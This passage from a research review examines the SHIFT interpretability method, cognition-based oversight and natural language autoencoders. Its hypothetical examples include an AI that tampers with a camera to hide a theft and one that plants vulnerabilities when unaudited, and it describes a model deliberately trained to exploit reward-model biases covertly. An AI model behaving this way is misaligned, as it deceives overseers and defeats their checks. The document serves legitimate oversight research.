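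They computed a direction for sycophancy from contrasting replies, again without an SAE, and penalised the model for relying on that direction during preference training. With one form of the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before this training, and the model kept nearly all of the training's benefit on six benchmarks. The approach also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. Marks had asked for a task on which SHIFT succeeds and deleting words fails. Deleting words fails on this task, but nobody seems to have tried SHIFT on it.

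### Has inspection revealed a cue that nobody had named?

The researchers knew which cues they wanted to remove before they examined the model: hair colour, bird backgrounds, written words, race, gender, Markdown, length and flattery. *ClasSAE* (2026) observes that this is usually true when people use SAEs to remove a bias or a category, and it proposes training the dictionary with class labels from the start. That is reasonable for a known cue, but it gives up SHIFT's one advantage over simpler methods, the ability to find cues that nobody identified in advance.

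Two of the experiments are partial exceptions. In the healthcare study, Ahsan and Wallace set out to look for race, an attribute that labels had supplied. But they learned from the feature's activating passages that the model connected race with cocaine, so they chose the cocaine test.

In the X-ray study, the general prompt led the language model to flag electrode leads, image borders and printed text such as "portable". Nobody had planted these. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the text could well help a classifier guess a diagnosis. But the prompt had asked for medical equipment, which includes the leads, and Fel and colleagues did not measure whether the probe used the borders or the text. The narrower prompt about tubes and drains gave similar accuracy, so there is no sign that removing the extra cues helped.

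## Could the method remove unwanted reasoning from AI systems?

The profession experiment is also a small version of the problem of judging an AI system when its outputs can't show whether it is good. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, proposed judging such a system by how it reaches its outputs, and called SHIFT the strongest proof of concept yet for using interpretability to reduce existential risk. Marks argued that anyone with a year to make a superintelligent AI safer through interpretability before its release should spend that year refining and scaling up SHIFT. Most of the method could plausibly carry over to such an AI, but the inspection step, which was easy for pronouns, may not, because the system may rely on knowledge that the person inspecting it lacks.

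### Judging how a system reaches its outputs

Developers often train AI systems to win the approval of human evaluators. Marks gives two examples of systems that could earn top scores and still be dangerous. The first guards a diamond in a vault, which evaluators check through a camera. It could let a thief take the diamond, then tamper with the camera to hide the loss. The second writes secure code when it expects an audit and inserts hidden vulnerabilities when it doesn't. Marks doesn't argue that such systems are likely, but thinks the first kind is plausible enough to pose a 5–10% existential risk.

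Most proposed remedies help people evaluate outputs, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. For example, two AIs might debate which answer is better, or one AI might break its work into steps that a person can check. Marks makes the pessimistic assumption that nobody can tell the good system from the bad one by its outputs, however much help they get. People would then have to judge a system by its internal computation. Marks calls this cognition-based oversight.

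One commenter objected that Marks had used "scalable oversight" too broadly. The term normally covers whether the actions a system has taken are good, not whether it would behave badly in some other situation. On the broader usage, scalable oversight would solve the whole safety problem. Marks mostly agreed and edited the post, but defended the connection to scalable oversight. Marks argued that evaluators could use signs of suspicious computation to choose which episodes to examine. If a system seemed to be computing something odd about one camera, they could check that camera for tampering.

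Used this way, interpretability only has to produce leads, and the evaluators end up with ordinary evidence. That would also partly answer an objection in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which argues that evidence of misalignment has to rest at least partly on behaviour. An account that makes a system's reasoning look malign could be enough if it also predicted what the system did, but when two systems behave identically, there is no such prediction to check.

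### Two classifiers that always agree

Marks simplifies the problem by replacing general AI systems with classifiers. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviorally identical on a set of inputs if $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every $x$ in the set. Suppose a good classifier $C_g$ does the intended task and a bad one $C_b$ does a different task, but they agree on an ambiguous set $D_a$. Someone who has only $D_a$ and the classifiers' activations on it must work out which classifier is more accurate on the full range of inputs, $D$. Marks calls this problem discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers (DBIC).

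The table shows how the profession experiment corresponds to the two cases that motivated the problem.

| | Profession | Truth | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended task | Is this person a nurse or a professor? | Is this statement true? | Is the diamond in the vault? |
| Ambiguous set | Male professors, female nurses | Statements that people judge reliably | Cases where the camera is accurate |
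| Good classifier predicts | Profession | Truth, as far as the AI can tell | Whether the diamond is there |
| Bad classifier predicts | Gender | What a smart human would believe | Whether the camera shows a diamond |
| They disagree on | Female professors, male nurses | Statements that people get wrong | Cases of tampering |

The truth case is a version of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. "Paris is the capital of France" belongs in the ambiguous set, but the claim that a long program will never return a harmful result might not belong there, because a smart human could easily misjudge it. In the tampering case, the camera reading is a label that is usually right, and the bad classifier learns to predict the label instead of the fact behind it.

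DBIC has two versions. In the relaxed version, researchers also have unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree, such as biographies of female professors with no professions attached. In the hard version, they have no such inputs, though they can still use general text. A commenter suggested using the method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* to sort SAE features into gender and profession automatically, but that method uses unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree, so it would apply only to the relaxed version.

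Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard version of DBIC. The experiment had one classifier to judge instead of two, but Marks thinks the task is harder without a good classifier for comparison. With two, an inspector could choose the one that relies on fewer suspicious features. SHIFT also repairs the bad classifier by ablation, which DBIC does not require.

Another commenter doubted that the experiment met the hard version's conditions, because the general text used to train and interpret the SAEs includes female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough to interpret the features about as well, because an inspector would still notice that a feature fires only on female pronouns. Those biographies couldn't rule out a feature that fires on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considers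 that a crazy hypothesis. Marks accepts that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

This reply is convincing about reading the features, but the SAEs still needed general text to learn separate features for gender and profession. That could be a serious obstacle to isolating truth, because people wrote the text and few passages in it present as true something every expert believes to be false. An SAE trained on such text may not learn separate features for truth and expert opinion.

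### Which steps carry over?

Marks expects the early steps, training SAEs and finding the features that matter to the classifier, to mostly work in the truth case. This assumes that SAEs capture all the important parts of the computation, which Marks grants for the sake of argument but calls unrealistic.

Marks expects the inspection step to fail completely. A person can tell a feature for "she" from one for "nurse" because they already know the difference. Suppose one feature represents "true" and another represents "true according to smart humans", and the inspector shares the beliefs of smart humans. Even if both features work perfectly, the inspector sees the following.

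| Statement | Inspector's belief | "True" feature | "True according to smart humans" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | True | Active | Active |
| Well-known falsehood | False | Inactive | Inactive |
| Fact that people wrongly reject | False | Active | Inactive |
| Falsehood that people wrongly accept | True | Inactive | Active |

The second feature matches the inspector's beliefs in every row, and the first seems to make mistakes. An inspector who trusted this evidence would keep the feature for human belief and ablate the one for truth. More examples would make the error look better supported. SHIFT would then have replaced a hard problem about outputs with an equally hard one about features, which is the danger Marks describes.

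A commenter pointed out that other features might reveal the bad classifier. It would be a warning sign if the classifier used a feature for how smart the person asking is, and this changed the answer itself and not just the wording. This is a good idea, but it could miss a classifier that had learned to predict the consensus of experts, since that wouldn't require any information about the person asking.

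Ablation raises a separate difficulty for a general assistant. A profession classifier has one narrow task, and gender features are irrelevant to it. An assistant has to represent people's beliefs to explain things to them, and it has to represent deception to discuss crime novels. Almost every feature is relevant to something it does, so an inspector would have to judge each feature in context. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which suppresses features during training, depends on the same judgments.

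### Making the inspection easier

Marks proposed two ways forward. One is to interpret features by their role in a circuit. Cognition-based oversight was meant to look beyond inputs and outputs, but the text that activates a feature and the words it promotes are only that feature's inputs and outputs. A functional interpretation would also consider which earlier features affect it and which later ones it affects. For instance, a feature for human belief might draw on features for who is speaking or what textbooks contain, while a feature for truth might draw on the model's own calculations. The thousands of circuits that Marks and colleagues had compiled automatically could help, though Marks calls that part of the work "pretty slapdash" and doubts that all the behaviours it found are real.

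The other way is to choose problems where interpretation is easy but success would still be valuable, and tampering is Marks's best example. The bad classifier's answer always depends on computations about the camera, and people can recognise a camera feature without knowing anything the AI doesn't. Marks thinks the good classifier doesn't need many of these computations. But the two classifiers may differ less than he thinks, because camera footage is good evidence about the diamond and a good classifier might well use it. An inspector would then have to tell whether the classifier treats the camera as evidence or as the thing to predict, which again requires understanding the feature's role in the circuit.

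*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives a different reason for hope, which depends on having several measurements. Suppose that a camera, a scale and a door sensor all indicate that a diamond is safe. They normally agree because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree because somebody falsified all three, so the model may arrive at the same readings through a different internal mechanism. A detector could look for that difference without anybody interpreting the features. The paper describes this view as quite speculative. Marks urged interpretability researchers to compete on the benchmark, which corresponds to the relaxed version of DBIC. If they couldn't succeed there, Marks would worry about whether the field could be useful elsewhere.

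Looking for unusual mechanisms in this way, known as mechanistic anomaly detection, has had mixed results. The research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". A simple detector distinguished the two modes with an average AUC of 0.95. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, 2025) tested a large variety of detectors on such models and found that none worked across all models and tasks. Even a reliable detector would only show that a mechanism was unusual, and somebody would still have to find out whether it was bad.

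### Tests on deception, reward models and misaligned models

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Hua proposed testing SHIFT on three tasks closer to these concerns: improving a probe that detects deception, making a reward model less sycophantic, and distinguishing ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. Hua also wanted comparisons with simpler tools such as linear probes, and argued that researchers should think harder about which concepts are worth separating. Later work has covered parts of each proposal but has not fully tested SHIFT.

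*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes trained on Gemma-2-27B's activations with probes trained on SAE features from one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE probes did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. The paper didn't ablate irrelevant features, so SHIFT could still have improved the probes, but the result suggests that splitting activations into features doesn't by itself make deception easier to detect.

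Sun and colleagues tried their ablation method on politeness as well as Markdown in reward models. Adding small politeness markers to the worse responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablating features raised it to 66.0%. Politeness is closer to flattery than formatting is, but the cue may again have been a short list of words.

They also argue that SAEs are necessary for this kind of repair. As evidence, they report that average accuracy fell from 66–71% to 48–60% when they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain responses from the activations. But this method subtracts the same vector from every response, including those without Markdown, so it shifts both kinds of response without removing the difference between them. Setting the component along that direction to a fixed value, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender in hiring,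 would have been a stronger baseline. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also used SAE features to detect and correct unreliable preferences without retraining, though it targeted instability in general, not sycophancy.

The work on misaligned models comes closest to SHIFT's first step. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of responses, one good and one bad, to the same prompts. For each of about two million features they computed

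$$\Delta_i = \operatorname*{mean}_t\Big[-\big((g_t^{\text{bad}} - g_t^{\text{good}})\cdot v_i\big)\,\big((x_t - \mu)\cdot v_i\big)\Big]$$

and averaged it over the pairs. Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\mu$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the slope of the loss on the bad or good response, where a low loss means that the model finds the response likely. A large positive value means that the feature favours the bad response over the good one. The formula is attribution patching with mean-ablation, applied to the contrast between two responses.

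Many of the 100 features with the highest scores could make the model more or less misaligned when Dupre la Tour and Mossing added or subtracted them. Fewer of the features chosen because their activations differed between a misaligned and an aligned model could do this. This supports choosing features by their effect, as SHIFT does. But calculating the scores requires good and bad responses that somebody can tell apart, which DBIC rules out.

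The top feature also shows how hard it is to judge relevance in a general assistant. It had the highest score here and in a second model, which endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. GPT-5 summarised the passages that most activated the feature as long political arguments, but the words the feature promoted included "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". Strengthening it made responses aggressive and incendiary. An inspector who read only the passages could easily mistake it for a harmless feature about politics and leave it on.

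### Describing activations in words

A newer tool changes the inspection step itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation $x$ in English, and another, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from that description. Marks is one of the researchers. If $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

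$$\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels. But it expresses the activation as text instead of a sum of dictionary features, so nobody has to guess a feature's meaning from the passages that activate it most.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs and SAEs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The model had been trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and had learned to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding it. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the root cause of its behavior. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the model's training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. The SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models. Someone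 applying SHIFT with those SAEs might therefore have ablated the chocolate feature without removing the model's motive to exploit reward models.

The NLA had some advantages over the SAE. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could have inherited knowledge of the invented documents, whereas the SAE learned only from general text. The layer also mattered. An NLA trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models.

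NLAs have also helped find a cause that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples. The SHIFT experiments contain no discovery like this. However, Claude's strange answers had already shown that something was wrong, so this wasn't a case where good and bad systems behaved alike.

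The descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the training goal, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

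*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one published NLA, using that NLA's own reconstructor to measure how well descriptions fitted an activation. The correct description fitted better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only in a single false claim, the correct description fitted better just 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. The difference between "true" and "true according to smart humans" is also a single claim, and would probably be harder to detect, because Denamganaï used only claims that the conversation could settle. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description,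 which slowed the growth of false claims.

Other tests are more encouraging about latent knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model didn't report directly. But people had the correct answers in all three tasks, so the tests don't cover cases where humans are mistaken.

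Bazzani and Mossing also built a test that resembles an ambiguous set. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed, then asked a language model to infer from the NLA's description whether the square had misled Qwen. Scores improved only during the first 100 steps of training, and better NLA designs didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square. SHIFT gets this kind of information from attribution. A combined method could use attribution to find the activations that matter and an NLA to describe them.

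The method would then need a way to remove what the NLA describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a rough one. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the NLA's description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and some of the new endings were garbled. The edit applied to a single token in a single poem, whereas SHIFT switches a feature off in every text the classifier reads.
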